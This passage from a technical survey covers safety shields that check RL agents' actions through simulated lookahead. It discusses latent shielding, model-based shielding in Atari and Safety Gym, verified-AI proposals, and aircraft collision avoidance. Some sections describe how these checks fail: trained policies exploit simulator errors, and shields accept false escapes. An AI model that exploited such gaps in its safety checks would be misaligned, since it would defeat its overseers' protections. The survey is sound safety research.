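Errors in atmospheric forecasts take far longer than half a second to double, but unlike in the table above, their growth rate isn't constant. Small disturbances grow faster than large ones and then feed into them, so errors grow faster the smaller they start. If the first tenfold improvement in measurement extends a forecast by one day, the next by half a day, and so on, halving each time, the total gain can never exceed two days. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect and usually estimate that it limits forecasts to about two weeks.

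Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, compared physics-based weather models with models trained on about 40 years of weather data. They started each model many times from slightly different conditions and measured how quickly the forecasts diverged. In the physics models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. None of the learned models they trained showed this effect, although learned models now beat the best physics models on many measures of accuracy. One learned model gave useful forecasts of pressure patterns for 9.1 days.

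They argue that both results have the same cause. The training data leave out the smallest and fastest processes, so the models learn how these processes affect large weather systems on average but not how quickly they amplify errors. They tested this idea on four existing versions of Pangu-Weather, a learned model, each of which moves forward by a different time step. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days and amplified small differences much faster.

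A version with one-hour steps also must run 24 times to cover a day, so its own errors have more chances to add up. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a small artificial system whose equations they knew. Models that learned from every variable at every step reproduced the rapid growth of errors, and their forecasts were about seven times worse.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) claims in its title a predictability limit more than twice as long as the usual estimate. The missing butterfly effect is a reason for caution about any such figure from a learned model, because if small errors grow too slowly in the model, the atmosphere will look more predictable than it is.

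A shield could fail in the same way. One way to check an uncertain prediction is to vary the starting state slightly and see whether the agent stays safe in every run. If the simulator underestimates how fast differences grow, all the runs will give the same result and the check will pass, even when the real outcome could be safe or unsafe. A good record of average forecasts wouldn't reveal the problem.

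### Why robots trained in inaccurate simulators can still work

Despite these errors, engineers regularly train robots in simulation for use in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues describe drones that learned to race in simulation and then beat human champions, and four-legged robots that cross difficult ground. They distinguish the sim-to-real gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between how well a policy does in simulation and in reality. The performance gap can be small even when the simulator's predictions are poor, because the policy keeps observing the results and correcting its actions.

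A short calculation shows how much these corrections matter. Suppose a simulator adds an error of d at every step, and the system multiplies the existing error by a factor a. After k steps, the total error is

d × (a^k − 1)/(a − 1),

or simply k × d if a is 1. Take an error of 1 mm per step, ten steps a second and a lookahead of five seconds.

| What happens to existing errors | Prediction error after five seconds |
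|---|---|
| They double every half second | 6.9 metres |
| They stay the same | 5 centimetres |
| A controller removes 10% of them at each step | Just under 1 centimetre |

A lookahead check can benefit from this because it starts from a new measurement before every action, so errors build up over only one horizon. It can also simulate a backup policy that corrects itself, such as a braking controller that keeps the car in its lane. A search over fixed sequences of actions has no such corrections, so its predictions become unreliable sooner.

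The calculation also gives a simple guarantee for a policy that moves from a simulator to a real robot. If the error per step never exceeds 1 mm and the controller always removes at least 10% of the deviation, the robot stays within 1 cm of the simulated path. A shield that keeps the simulated path more than 1 cm from every obstacle will then prevent any collision. But the 1 mm limit has to be measured on the real robot, and it may not hold on a wet floor or with a worn gear.

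Probabilistic guarantees are harder to obtain. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem for inexact simulators requires the predicted next-state probabilities to be almost correct at every step. A simulator that predicts a single end position for a pushed block assigns that position a probability of 100%, but the end positions of real pushes spread over several millimetres. The simulator therefore fails the condition completely, even if its prediction is close to the average. A distance margin is more useful in such cases.

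A policy trained in simulation can also score well by exploiting the simulator's mistakes, as Aljalbout and colleagues warn. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) describes earlier research in which simulated robots learned to take shortcuts through places where no real robot could go. It also cites a finding that policies sometimes transfer better from a less detailed simulator, which suggests that extra detail can give a policy more to exploit.

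A shield that searches for an escape can also choose one that works only because of a simulator error. Suppose a car can no longer avoid a crash, but the simulator wrongly labels one in 10,000 fatal sequences as safe. If the errors are independent, a million sequences will include about 100 false escapes, and the shield will accept the first one it finds. A shield that checks only a single backup policy would be wrong about once in 10,000 such cases. A larger search takes more computing and, when the simulator is inexact, can also make the shield more likely to accept a false escape.

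### Faster engines and more accurate ones

Much recent work on physics engines, the programs that calculate motion and contact, has gone into speed. Aljalbout and colleagues report that modern engines simulate thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, which can do thousands of similar calculations in parallel. Some engines achieve this partly by simplifying the physics. Le Lidec and colleagues note that Isaac Gym and Brax use elementary models of contact and concentrate on running many copies in parallel. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) presents a newer engine for graphics processors that calculates contact analytically and is meant mainly for robot tasks that involve a lot of contact.

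This kind of speed helps a check that samples many futures, since the 1,060 traces needed for an estimate accurate to five percentage points could run in parallel. It helps less with a single long trace, because each step needs the result of the previous one.

Extra traces also don't correct an error that all of them share. If a simulator puts the block 47 mm from its real average position on Delrin, it will do so in every run. Averaging removes only the random part of the error, which on Delrin was much smaller.

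Engineers can use a simulator's speed to reduce errors that come from the calculation itself. The simplified method that made the sliding cube bounce has an error proportional to the time step, so making the steps ten times shorter cuts the error to a tenth but takes about ten times as much computation. A fast simulator also allows more cautious checks. The friction coefficient of Delrin fell from 0.16 to 0.12 during the wear test, so a shield could simulate several values in that range and allow an action only if it is safe with all of them. Simulating several values does not correct for effects the simulator leaves out, such as friction that depends on direction.

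Better accuracy otherwise has to come from real data. In system identification, engineers adjust parameters such as mass, friction and delay until the simulator reproduces recorded movements. Aljalbout and colleagues report that this has repeatedly helped robot controllers developed in simulation work in the real world. It works less well when the simulator's equations are wrong, for example because they treat a soft object as rigid. Engineers can then add a residual model, a small learned program that corrects the simulator's output. One such model adds the air forces on a fast drone that the standard equations omit.

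The pushing experiments suggest a limit to what fitting a model to real data can achieve. Bauza and Rodriguez compared their fitted model with a standard analytical one on a scale where 0 is perfect and 3 is no better than always predicting the average movement. The analytical model scored 0.72 and the fitted one 0.37. The fitted model beat the analytical one with fewer than 100 samples and stopped improving after 1,000, or about five minutes of pushing. The model in *A Fast Stochastic Contact Model for Planar Pushing and Grasping* (Zhou, Bagnell and Mason, 2017), which builds in more physics, also improved little with more training data. The remaining errors must come from things the models left out or from real variation, and more data of the same kind won't remove either.

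The physical values of parameters also drift after engineers fit them. A simulator that matched a new sheet of Delrin would have a friction coefficient about 30% too high after 100 passes of the block. A shield in long-term use would need regular new measurements and a way to detect when its predictions stop matching what the robot does.

### Verifying AI against a model of the world

Some researchers want to apply the same basic idea to AI systems far beyond robotics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. It needs three components:

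- a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states what must not happen;
- a verifier, which shows that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In an Atari shield with an exhaustive search, the emulator is a small world model, the safety labels are a small specification, and the search is a verifier that covers only the next H steps.

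The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has a programme to develop this approach. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, that the first version, from early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could bring real economic benefits in safety-critical fields. The programme's Technical Area 2 was to develop a general workflow for producing AI systems with such guarantees, but ARIA cancelled it in late 2025.

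In an interview published by ARIA (2025), David Dalrymple, who then led the programme, explained the decision. He had come to expect that none of the applicants for the second phase would succeed. He also thought a dedicated team had become less valuable, because he expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon without one. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and the programme now focuses on mathematical tools for checking AI and their use in cybersecurity. ARIA had earlier named microelectronics as another likely first application.

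Programs and computer chips follow written rules, so they are much closer to an Atari game than a street or a hospital is. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI, not to any difficulty in modelling the physical world. Still, the new focus means the programme's first results will provide little evidence of whether the approach can work there.

The main objection to the proposal is that nobody has a suitable model of the physical and social world or knows how to build one. Evidence from simulators partly supports this objection. A standard simulator can be several centimetres wrong about one slow push of a steel block. An AI system that manages a power grid or advises a government would affect millions of people whose reactions no equation describes. A proof about a wrong model could also give people false confidence.

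*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the world model doesn't need to be complete, and that its level of detail can depend on the safety specification and on how people use the system. Where feasible, the model should also be conservative, meaning that it covers every outcome that can really occur and more. An action that is safe in all of these outcomes is safe in the real one, even if the model can't predict which one that will be.

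This works well for the car approaching a wall. At 30 m/s it needs 75 metres to stop on a dry road and 150 metres on a wet road that halves its braking force. A shield that always assumes a wet road needs no information about the weather. On a dry road it makes the car slow down earlier than necessary, which takes some extra time but isn't dangerous. The guarantee fails only if the real road is worse than the assumed one. On ice that reduces braking to a sixth of its dry value, the car would need 450 metres.

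People are harder to cover this way. Suppose a conservative model allows any pedestrian to run into the road at 3 m/s at any moment. A pedestrian standing 2 metres from the car's path can reach it in two thirds of a second. A car that reacts instantly and brakes at 6 m/s² is certain to stop in time or pass first only if it is travelling at 8 m/s (29 km/h) or less. With a pedestrian half a metre away, the limit falls to 2 m/s, a slow jogging pace. A car with this shield could hardly use a busy street. It could drive faster if the model assumed that pedestrians usually look before they cross, but the guarantee would then hold only for pedestrians who do look.

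## Experiments with learned simulators

Researchers have tested learned simulators for safety checks mainly in games and on simulated robots, where they can count every accident. One of these studies also tested an exact simulator, so its results show how much less safe an agent is when its safety check uses a learned one.

### Latent shielding

He and colleagues introduced latent shielding, in which the shield uses a simulator that the agent learns while it acts. They built it on Dreamer, an agent that practises inside the simulator it learns. Dreamer compresses what it has observed so far into a list of numbers called the latent state, which had 230 entries in one of their tasks. At each step, it estimates part of the new latent state twice, once using the latest image from the environment and once using only the previous latent state and the action. Training makes the two estimates agree,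 so the simulator can eventually run forward without images.

Another network labels each latent state as safe or unsafe. Before each action, the shield samples up to 20 traces. With the settings He and colleagues list, it rejects the action if more than 15% of the traces, or at least four of 20, contain an unsafe state. This test is coarse, because even with a perfect simulator, an action with a 30% risk of leading to an unsafe state would pass about one time in nine. If the shield rejects every action, it picks one at random.

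The experiments with latent shielding used two small tasks. In a grid world, the agent sees a picture of the grid and moves to targets while avoiding red squares, and the shield looks two steps ahead. In a driving task, a car has 20 steps to get as close as possible to a cliff edge without going over, and its controls sometimes repeat the previous input. The shield looks six steps ahead in this task. Later papers list a horizon of 15 for latent shielding, but that is the length of the traces on which Dreamer trains its policy, not the shield's lookahead.

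The table gives the average number of violations during training over five runs. The shield in the last column uses an exact simulator.

| Task | No shield | Learned simulator | Exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, same grid every time | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Grid world, generated grids | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Car, controls repeat 10% of the time | 90 | 58 | 24 |
| Car, controls repeat 50% of the time | 158 | 92 | 80 |

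In the grid world, the exact simulator prevented every violation. The learned simulator prevented 45% of them on the fixed grid and 8% on the generated grids, and the latter reduction is well within the variation between runs. The car still went over the cliff with an exact simulator, because its controls stuck at random and the shield could choose among only four levels of acceleration.

The learned simulator did better after training. Violations on the generated grids fell from 33.7 per episode without a shield to 4.5 with one, and on the fixed grid from 2.25 to 0.30. It did worse during training because the labelling network can recognise a red square only after the agent has entered some. He and colleagues call these early violations a necessary sacrifice unless somebody can train the simulator beforehand. They also found that an agent shielded by the exact simulator never entered a red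 square but learned a less accurate model of the grid.

A poorly trained shield can also prevent its own improvement. If the network labels every state unsafe, the shield keeps blocking the agent, the agent collects little new data, and the labels stay wrong. He and colleagues therefore left the shield off for the first ten episodes in the grid world, then used it in every third episode, then every second, and in every episode after the 30th. Agents with this schedule earned more reward in their first 100 episodes than agents shielded from the start.

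### Approximate model-based shielding

Goodall and Belardinelli extended latent shielding in 2023 with two more learned components, a safety critic and a backup policy. They kept the simulated traces to 15 steps, because longer ones accumulate too much error, and used the critic to estimate the danger after that. The version they called approximate model-based shielding uses DreamerV3, a later form of Dreamer. For each decision in an Atari game, it works as follows:

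1. The simulator turns the latest screen and the agent's past observations into a latent state.
2. The task policy, which the agent trains only to earn reward, proposes an action.
3. The shield samples 512 traces of 15 steps. Each starts with the proposed action and then follows the task policy.
4. A trained predictor estimates the cost of each simulated state. The true cost is 10 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one, but the predictor can give values in between.
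5. Two safety critics estimate the cost that lies beyond the end of each trace, and the shield adds the lower estimate.
6. The shield counts a trace as safe if its total discounted cost is less than that of a single violation 30 steps ahead. With a discount factor of 0.997, this limit is 9.17.
7. If at least 99% of the traces are safe, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses.

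The shield requires 99% of the traces to be safe because it starts with a permitted risk of 10% and subtracts nine percentage points to allow for errors in its estimate, leaving 1%. At most five of the 512 traces may therefore be unsafe.

The shield simulates 7,680 steps per decision, compared with about two million for an exhaustive five-step search, because it follows only the agent's own policy.

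The backup policy trains in the same simulator, and its only objective is to keep predicted costs low. Engineers can use a hand-written policy instead, such as braking, if they have one. Unlike Bastani's shield, this shield doesn't simulate the backup policy before handing over control, so it may replace one dangerous action with another, especially early in training, when the backup policy has learned little.

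Taking the lower of two critic estimates also makes the shield less cautious. Goodall and Belardinelli do this because critics tend to overestimate danger, which would cause many needless interventions. But if both critics underestimate a danger, the shield uses the less accurate estimate.

The limit of 9.17 creates a further weakness. A critic estimates the average future cost, so a state from which half of all continuations soon crash has a value of about 5, and a trace that ends there counts as safe. The critics' estimates can make a trace count as unsafe only if the predicted probability of a crash is above roughly 90%. The shield is better at handling uncertain crashes within the first 15 steps, because some of the sampled traces then include the crash.

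The limit also makes the 30-step horizon approximate. The discount factor is so close to 1 that a violation 30 steps ahead is weighted only 0.3% more than one 31 steps ahead, so a 5% error in the critic's estimate moves the effective horizon by about 16 steps.

### How errors add up over the horizon

Suppose that at every step, the learned simulator's probability for any event is within α of the true one. One can then pair each simulated trace with a real one so that the two have at most an α chance of diverging at each step, and therefore at most an αH chance of diverging within H steps. The simulated risk therefore differs from the real risk by at most αH.

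For the 2023 shield, with a total allowed error ε of 0.09 and a horizon H of 30 steps, the theorem's limit of ε/H per step is 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points.

This limit is slightly too generous. The proof assumes that the simulator's errors add up to at most half of ε, or 4.5 percentage points, and leaves the other half for sampling error. But if every real step carries a 0.3% risk of a crash that the simulator never predicts, the real risk over 30 steps is 8.6% and the simulated risk is zero. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses a stricter condition. It requires the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to be at most ε²/(2H²). By a standard inequality, the error per step is then at most ε/(2H), which is 0.0015 in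 this example and keeps the total within 4.5 points.

The number of traces also falls short of what the theorem requires, which is four times as many as with an exact simulator. The 2023 paper gives δ, the chance of an error larger than ε, as 1%, and this takes about 1,300 traces. With 512 traces, the theorem gives

δ = 2e^(−512 × 0.09²/2) = 2e^(−2.07),

or about 25%.

That 25% is an upper limit, and the sampling error is much smaller. Suppose the real risk of an action is 10% and the simulator understates it by 4.5 points, so that 5.5% of simulated traces are unsafe. On average, about 28 of the 512 traces would be unsafe, and the chance of finding five or fewer is less than one in ten million. The sample is large enough if the simulator is as accurate as the theorem assumes. Nobody knows whether it was that accurate, because the experiments measured violations and scores, not the simulator's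 error at each step.

Guaranteeing such accuracy from data alone takes many trials. Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how much data an agent needs if it only counts what follows each action in each state. In a grid with four moves and four possible next squares, the agent must try every move in every square more than 14 million times to have 99% confidence that its error is at most 0.003. Their Atari agents took ten million actions in total. A neural network can learn from far less data because experience in one state improves its predictions for similar states, but the number of trials then no longer guarantees that the error is small.

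Dreamer's training reduces the difference between the latent state predicted without an image and the one estimated with it. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that this difference is an upper limit on the error in the underlying state. But the theorem requires the error to be small in every state, or at least in every state that matters for safety, and training only reduces the average difference over the states in the agent's records. As the agent becomes safer, dangerous states make up a smaller share of that average.

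### Results in five Atari games

The 2023 experiments used the safety labels from the earlier Atari study. Each agent made ten million decisions and held each input for four frames, so a 30-step horizon covers two seconds of play. The platform also repeated the previous input a quarter of the time. Violations in the table are totals over all of training, and the scores are each agent's best in a single game.

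| Game | Violations, plain DreamerV3 | Violations with the shield | Change | Best score, plain DreamerV3 | Best score with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | −33% | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | −92% | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | −21% | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | −97% | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | −45% | 4,860 | 145,550 |

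The shielded agent committed fewer violations in all five games, and its best score was much higher in two of them. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that safety and reward were correlated in these games. In Seaquest, for example, a submarine that doesn't run out of oxygen can keep scoring.

The shielded agent still committed thousands of violations, averaging about one a minute in Kung-Fu Master and one every five seconds in Enduro, a racing game in which the rule was not to crash. These averages include early training, when the simulator, critics and backup policy had learned very little, so the rate by the end of training may be lower.

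Each figure also comes from a single training run. Two runs of the same algorithm can turn out very differently, so the 97% fall in Kung-Fu Master is more convincing than the 21% fall in Enduro. In Enduro, two agents that use neither a simulator nor a shield, IQN and Rainbow, committed only 129,012 and 108,000 violations, so the choice of training method mattered at least as much there as the shield did.

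A third version of DreamerV3 was trained with an adjustable penalty for violations instead of a shield. It did better than plain DreamerV3 in three games and worse in the other two, with 567,559 violations in Kung-Fu Master. The paper does not include a comparison with the shield that uses the exact emulator, because that shield is too slow to run throughout training.

### When the policy and the shield work against each other

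In many tasks, the most rewarding route is dangerous. The 2024 paper by Goodall and Belardinelli extends the method to Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a small robot drives to a goal past hazards. The robot's steering and acceleration vary continuously, and it sees only images.

The unmodified shield gave erratic results. Goodall and Belardinelli think this happened because the task policy and the backup policy work against each other. The task policy keeps heading straight through a hazard toward the goal, and the backup policy keeps braking. Neither steers the robot around the hazard, because the task policy is trained only on reward and the backup policy only on safety.

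They solved this by training the task policy on reward minus a multiple of the predicted cost, so that it learns to take safe routes itself. He and colleagues had already used a similar penalty in 2021, but the 2023 version had none. The table compares an agent that has the shield and this simple penalty with one that has an adjustable penalty but no shield. The figures are averages over five runs.

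| Task | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield | Return without the shield | Return with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, easier course | 24,996 | 9,354 | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| Simple robot, harder course | 52,157 | 29,720 | 15.8 | 10.6 |
| Car | 28,639 | 11,423 | 11.2 | 8.9 |

The shield prevented between 43% and 63% of the violations, and the agents earned between 10% and 33% less reward. These results are stronger evidence than the Atari ones because they come from repeated runs and a comparison with an agent that was also trained to act safely. The lower reward is a drawback that the Atari games had not revealed. It is partly due to slower learning, since the shielded agents on the harder course were still improving when training stopped. In a run ten times as long on the easier course, the agent with the simple penalty became unstable, while agents with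 two more elaborate penalties remained stable.

### What happens when the horizon changes

A longer horizon reveals more distant dangers, but errors add up over more steps. Two studies from 2026 varied the horizon and kept the rest of the method fixed.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) tests an agent that knows which next states are possible but must learn how likely each one is. The agent counts what happens after each action, and every 1,000 episodes a program computes a new shield from the counts. The shield normally allows an action if some continuation keeps the estimated risk over the next H steps at or below 5%. Because the environments have at most 2,000 states, the program can work through the states instead of the action sequences, which makes a horizon of 200 steps feasible.

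In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other pays more but can lead to an unsafe state. In the gravity environment, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, which may pull it in. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

| Horizon | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
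|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 steps | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 steps | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, agents with a shield that looked 75 steps ahead took the risky road and were no safer than unshielded agents, which also took it and ended up unsafe 40.1% of the time. Most of the danger must have appeared after the first 75 steps, because otherwise the 5% limit would have ruled out the risky road. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, the agents took the safe road. In the gravity environment, each increase in the horizon made the agent safer but reduced its reward, which had almost disappeared at 200 steps.

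The horizon hardly mattered in the other three environments. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, for example, 8.2% or 8.3% of episodes were unsafe at every horizon from six steps to 200. A short lookahead is enough when the danger is always close or when looking further ahead reveals no better choice. An engineer may not know in advance which environments are like this.

These agents never reached the point where a longer horizon made the shield less reliable. They had an advantage over Dreamer, because they already knew every possible transition and had to estimate only the probabilities. The simulated four-legged robot in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) did reach that point. Its safety critic predicts whether the robot will stay on its feet for the next H steps. The critic learns from recorded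 walks, in which each moment is labelled unsafe if the robot fell within the next H steps.

This shield doesn't simulate the next H steps while the robot walks. The critic gives its prediction in a single calculation, so a longer horizon adds no computing time. If the predicted safety falls too quickly, the shield changes the robot's action from u to

u + a × (c − a·u)/(‖a‖² + σ²/λ).

Here a is the direction in which changing the action raises the predicted safety fastest, and c is the value that a·u must reach. σ measures how much the shield's several critics disagree, and λ is a constant. When the critics disagree more, the denominator grows and the correction shrinks. A smaller correction could be dangerous in unfamiliar situations, but the shield partly compensates by basing its prediction on the more pessimistic critics.

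Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground and then tested it with stronger pushes, on both flat and uneven ground. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise. Shorter horizons missed falls that develop over several steps. With 50 steps, the robot tended to do worse than with moderate horizons, even though the critic was supposed to give earlier warnings.

They attribute this to training. A fall 50 steps later may result from a push that came after the recorded moment, so the label is a less reliable sign that the robot was already in danger of falling. Critics with long horizons also overfit to flat ground and became too cautious elsewhere, and the extra interventions could themselves lower the robot's success rate. The experiments were all in simulation, so the best horizon for a real robot may differ.

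Ju and colleagues also address the shortage of dangerous examples that affects every learned shield. Falls become rarer as the robot improves, and a critic trained only on recent data could lose its ability to predict them. They therefore store unsafe moments separately and include a fixed share of them in every round of training.

### Allowing for errors in the simulator

A shield can also treat the learned probabilities as uncertain and assume the worst. Brorholt and colleagues give each probability a range instead of a single value. Suppose the data show that an action's risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the permitted risk is 20%. A robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it. As the agent collects more data, the range narrows and the two shields' decisions converge.

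The robust shield can prevent the agent from learning which actions are safe. At the start, every unfamiliar action has a wide range and looks dangerous, so the shield blocks it and the agent gets no data about it. Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield for 5% of its decisions and pick any action at random. The agent then keeps collecting data, but some of the random actions cause accidents.

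Assuming the worst didn't always lead to safer behaviour either. In the aircraft task, agents with a robust shield settled early on a mediocre route. They flew it so often that its risk became well known, while better routes looked worse because their estimated risks still had wide ranges. The shield then kept the agents on the mediocre route.

Robust sparse sampling, a planning method from 2025, applies the same principle to the search tree of Kearns, Mansour and Ng. It replaces the ordinary average over sampled next states with the lowest average consistent with a given error in the simulator's probabilities. If that error is α, the worst case moves a probability of α from the best outcome to the worst. For example, if 99 of 100 sampled next states are safe and one is a crash, the ordinary estimate of safety is 99%. With an α of 5%, the robust estimate is 94%. The tree still grows exponentially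 with the horizon.

A crash that appears in none of the samples is harder to allow for. If the planner only shifts probability between sampled states, 100 safe samples still give an estimated safety of 100%. If it also allows for an unseen crash at every step, the guaranteed safety over 30 steps is at most (1 − α)^30, which is 91% for an α of 0.3% but only 74% for an α of 1%. With a permitted risk of 10%, the planner would reject every action unless α were below about 0.35%, which is close to the accuracy that the 2023 theorem requires. Robust planning therefore can't make up for an inaccurate simulator, but if α is measured correctly, it can make the agent miss opportunities rather than cause accidents.

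### Video models

The largest learned simulators generate video. Google DeepMind has used its video model Veo to evaluate robot policies based on its Gemini Robotics models. A video model can show a robot arm in a kitchen that engineers never built or modeled in a physics simulator.

Evaluating a policy is easier than shielding one. Suppose two policies succeed 80% and 60% of the time, and the video model predicts 50% and 35%. Both predictions are far too low, but they still show a developer which policy is better. A shield has to decide whether one particular movement, such as reaching past a glass at the edge of a table, is safe enough. That requires an accurate probability for that movement, which a correct ranking of policies over hundreds of trials doesn't provide.

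## Lookahead in use outside games: aircraft, cars and software agents

Since the mid-1990s, large airliners have used a simple form of lookahead called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which predicts the paths of nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. Driving software predicts where other road users will be a few seconds from now, and some software agents try out several clicks on a website before settling on one. None of these systems has an exact copy of its surroundings, and even with one, it could not search every possible future.

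### How TCAS simulates a few manoeuvres

TCAS is a last resort for when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep aircraft apart. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how it chooses its advice:

1. It extends the current paths of both aircraft in straight lines.
2. If they will soon pass too close, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft.
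3. It simulates several manoeuvres in that direction and picks the gentlest one that leaves enough distance.

Each simulated manoeuvre starts after a five-second delay to allow for the pilots' reaction time. The search stays small because TCAS treats a manoeuvre as one fixed movement and doesn't choose again every second, so ten manoeuvres need ten traces however far ahead the simulation runs.

Earlier simulation studies estimated that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold if one of the two aircraft carries it, and about 62-fold if both carry it and their pilots follow its instructions. Katz and colleagues also report that the rate of mid-air collisions among jet airliners has fallen almost a hundredfold since 1970, to about one in 650 million flight hours. TCAS accounts for only part of this drop, because air traffic control and pilot training improved over the same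 period.

The weakest part of the TCAS simulation is its model of people. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. Reversing the advice to the other crew would have prevented the collision, but the TCAS rules didn't allow it. TCAS also raises many unnecessary alarms, and in some situations more than 80% of its alerts come during normal flying with no risk of collision.

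### Calculating the advice in advance

The successor to TCAS, ACAS X, does most of its lookahead before the aircraft takes off. A program calculates a large table of costs, and the system on board only looks up the current situation. The version for airliners describes an encounter with five variables:

- the difference in altitude between the two aircraft;
- the vertical speed of the pilots' own aircraft;
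- the vertical speed of the other aircraft, called the intruder;
- the time left until the two are too close horizontally;
- the advice that the pilots have already received.

These variables reduce all the horizontal movement to the time remaining. That works because this version only tells pilots to change their vertical speed, which has little effect on the horizontal paths.

The program also needs a probabilistic model of what happens next. In this model, the intruder speeds up or slows down at random, and the pilots take a random time to respond. A near-collision has a large cost, while an alert has a small one, as does a change of advice. The program then fills in the table backwards:

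1. With no time remaining, states in which the aircraft are at almost the same altitude get the cost of a collision, and all other states cost nothing.
2. One step earlier, the program uses the model to find the likely next states for each possible piece of advice. The cost of the advice is its own cost plus the average cost of those next states, weighted by their probabilities.
3. The cost of each state is the cost of the best advice available there.
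4. The program repeats this for earlier and earlier times.

A small example shows what kind of behaviour this produces. Suppose a collision costs 1,000 points and an alert costs 1.

| Situation | Collision risk without an alert | Collision risk with an alert | Cost without an alert | Cost with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little danger | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Real danger | 2% | 0.5% | 20 | 6 |
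| Too late to avoid | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 1,001 |

The system gives an alert only in the second situation. In the third, an alert would add a penalty without changing the outcome. Katz and colleagues describe the same pattern in a simplified version of the real table, which recommends no action when neither a climb nor a descent can prevent the collision. The table also sometimes recommends waiting when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, because a few more seconds may show which of them will end up higher. A search for one fixed sequence of safe actions can't produce this behaviour, because it doesn't account for information the system will receive later.

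### What the table costs

Kochenderfer and colleagues note that the number of possible trajectories in this problem exceeds the number of particles in the universe. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 pieces of advice, plus the option of giving none. If all 17 choices were available every second for 40 seconds, there would be about 1.7 × 10^49 sequences, not counting the branches added by chance events. But the model needs only about 10 million states. In 2012, an ordinary desktop computer took about ten minutes to calculate the table, which filled 300 megabytes.

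The onboard system looks up its advice once a second. Because sensors don't measure the situation exactly, it looks up several likely states and averages their costs, weighted by likelihood. Collision avoidance systems are most active in the last minute before a possible collision. In the helicopter version, ACAS Xr, the first suggestions come about 90 seconds before the closest approach, and direct commands come about 30 seconds before it (NASA, 2023).

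The table avoids exponential growth with the horizon, but *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out that its size grows exponentially with the number of variables. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also tell an aircraft to turn, so it can't compress the horizontal movement into one number. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table for turns has seven variables and originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing states where the costs change only gradually left 120 million states with five actions each, or 600 million numbers. These still take up more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified aircraft computers can hold about 120 megabytes.

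Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table in 2.4 megabytes. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the reduced table on most measures, partly because it smoothed the jumps between neighbouring entries. But it only approximates the table, so its advice could be wrong in an untested situation. Researchers have since developed methods to prove properties of such networks, for example that a network always recommends climbing when both aircraft are in level flight and the intruder is below.

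A single table covering several intruders at once would be far too large. In the table for turns, each additional intruder would add five variables: its distance, direction, heading and speed, and the time until it is too close vertically. With ten values per variable, a second intruder would multiply the 120 million states by 100,000. ACAS X looks up each intruder separately, finds each action's worst result for any intruder, and picks the action whose worst result is best. If a climb is excellent for avoiding one aircraft but dangerous because of another, and levelling off is acceptable for both, it recommends levelling off. This is an approximation, because each lookup assumes that the aircraft can later respond to one intruder without having to avoid the others.

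### How well the aircraft systems have done in tests

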